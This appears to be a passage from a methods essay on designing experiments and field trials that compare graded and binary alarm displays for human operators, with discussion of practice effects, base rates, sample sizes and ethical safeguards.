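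Experimenters should measure response latency from the start of the event. Some faults should develop gradually and pass the lower threshold ten seconds before the upper one, so that the liberal binary alarm sounds as early as the three-stage warning. Several driving experiments lacked this comparison with a single early alert. If people act sooner with the liberal alarm, the three-stage warning has led some of them to wait. Other faults should go straight to the top level, so that the lower level gives no extra notice.

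Experts should score intervention quality from recordings of the plant and the operator's actions, without seeing or hearing the alerts, so they cannot favour a display. They should judge each action before they learn how the event ended, since a lucky outcome can make a poor decision look sound. Two experts should score every recording separately, using criteria set before the experiment.

### Practice, rare events and expertise

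People's responses change as they get used to an alarm, so a short experiment can give the wrong answer. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students do 100 trials of the drone task with a binary aid whose alarms were right 70 percent of the time. The students did not know its reliability in advance but received feedback after each trial.

| Measure | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
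|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed without checking | 29% | 54% |
| Silent trials accepted without checking | 44% | 65% |
| Tracking score | 156 | 202 |
| Threat detection score | 102 | 99 |

The students improved at tracking but not at detecting threats, so practice mainly changed how they divided their attention. A researcher who stopped after 25 trials would have concluded that people check most alarms.

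The averages also combine two very different groups. In the last quarter, 16 students followed more than 90 percent of alarms without checking, while 15 followed less than 10 percent without checking. Most students were not probability matching, even though the average moved closer to the alarm's reliability, as it would if everyone were.

Schuler and Yang describe the low group as discarding the aid, but their measure would also put students who carefully checked every alarm in that group. Schuler's larger experiment, which counted checking and ignoring separately, suggests that many of the low group were checking. Among the 25 students in the larger experiment with the most reliable alarms, seven checked nearly every alarm in the last quarter and none ignored nearly every alarm. An experiment on grading should therefore count acting, ignoring and checking separately at each alert level,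 and report how individuals behaved as well as the average.

A change in the base rate can reverse a result even if behaviour stays the same. According to Grier et al. (2003), critical signals typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events in laboratory studies of vigilance, and may be rarer in real work. The proposed experiment's 5 percent is at the top of that range but well below the 30 percent in the simulated chemical plant. If the rate fell to 0.5 percent and the detector and thresholds stayed the same, the share of true alarms would fall from 40 to about 6 percent. Participants who could not check should then ignore even the alarms if a miss is ten times as bad as a needless intervention.

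Using the lower rate throughout would take too long. At 5 percent, a participant sees six critical events at the warning level in 1,000 cases, which takes a little over two hours at eight seconds a case. At 0.5 percent, seeing six would take 10,000 cases and more than 22 hours. A smaller group could work at the lower rate over several days to test whether people's responses to each level change when almost every alert is false.

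Experienced operators may also behave differently from students. They can recognise a fault from the pattern of several gauges, which gives them evidence beyond the alert, and they may have habits from years of using older alarms. Professionals are scarce, so they should repeat only the most informative comparison, between the three-stage display and the conservative alarm with easy checks.

### How many participants

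A serious silent failure is a surprise only once, so each participant can contribute one result. Suppose 35 percent of people miss the failure with one display and 20 percent with another. The approximate number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 people per group. With 15 people per group, about the number Zirk and colleagues had for each display, the chance of detecting the same difference would be only about 15 percent.

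Ordinary low-level events require fewer participants because each person sees six. Six responses from one person provide less information than single responses from six people, since some people ignore nearly all warnings and others almost none. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2, the study needs 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2 times as many responses. Detecting the same fall from 35 to 20 percent then takes 270 responses per group, or 45 people.

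With 45 people in each of the 16 combinations, the experiment needs 720 participants. Each display then has 180 users across its four combinations, enough to compare the displays on the single silent failure. That is too few to show that grading helps more with easy checks than with laborious ones on that failure. Detecting a 15-point difference between two such effects takes about four times as many people as detecting one 15-point effect, or roughly 1,080 for two displays. Researchers should therefore test that difference on the ordinary events or on total loss, and choose their main comparisons before they see the data.

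### A trial in working control rooms or hospitals

A field trial that randomly assigns graded or binary displays to hospital wards or control rooms could show what operators do after six months, when they know which alerts their colleagues ignore. Even a two-hour session cannot show this. Randomizing by individual operator would work less well, because people on the same shift hear each other's alarms and talk about them. Randomizing by shift would give more groups to compare, but staff who rotate would keep changing displays and might confuse the meanings of the alerts.

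Each unit could use one display for three months and then the other, in random order. Researchers could leave out data from the first few weeks after each change, while staff are still learning. Habits from the first display may last longer than that, so the researchers should also compare the units using data from the first period alone.

Events in the same ward resemble one another because they involve similar staff and patients, so a trial needs many wards. If 20 wards each contribute 200 critical events, and the correlation between events in the same ward is only 0.02, the 4,000 events carry about as much information as 800 independent ones, since each counts for 1 / (1 + 199 × 0.02) of an event. Adding wards helps much more than adding events from the same wards.

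A trial on real patients or in a running plant also needs safeguards that a simulator study does not. The graded system should first run for several weeks with its alert levels hidden from staff, while researchers measure how often each level is right. Researchers should not deliberately miscalibrate a display or introduce a failure. Both displays should keep every alarm that regulations require, so that the trial changes only the less certain alerts. An ethics board should decide whose consent the trial needs, and an independent committee should review serious missed events as they occur and stop the trial if it meets criteria set in advance. Managers should not receive records of individual operators, partly for fairness and partly because staff who fear discipline may acknowledge every alert to look diligent.

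A field trial can measure things that a simulator cannot reproduce well, such as whether staff mute the warnings, whether they mention unresolved ones at handover, how graded alerts compete for attention with alarms from other equipment, and whether fewer people come to harm. It can also show whether operators gradually stop responding to an alert level that was useful at first.

Field observation is a poor way to study silent failures, because researchers may never learn about an event that the system didn't flag and the staff didn't notice. Experts can review a random sample of cases without an alert, but if 0.3 percent of these are critical, reviewing 1,000 will turn up only about three. In a simulator, the experimenter knows exactly when each failure began and can present the same one to every participant.
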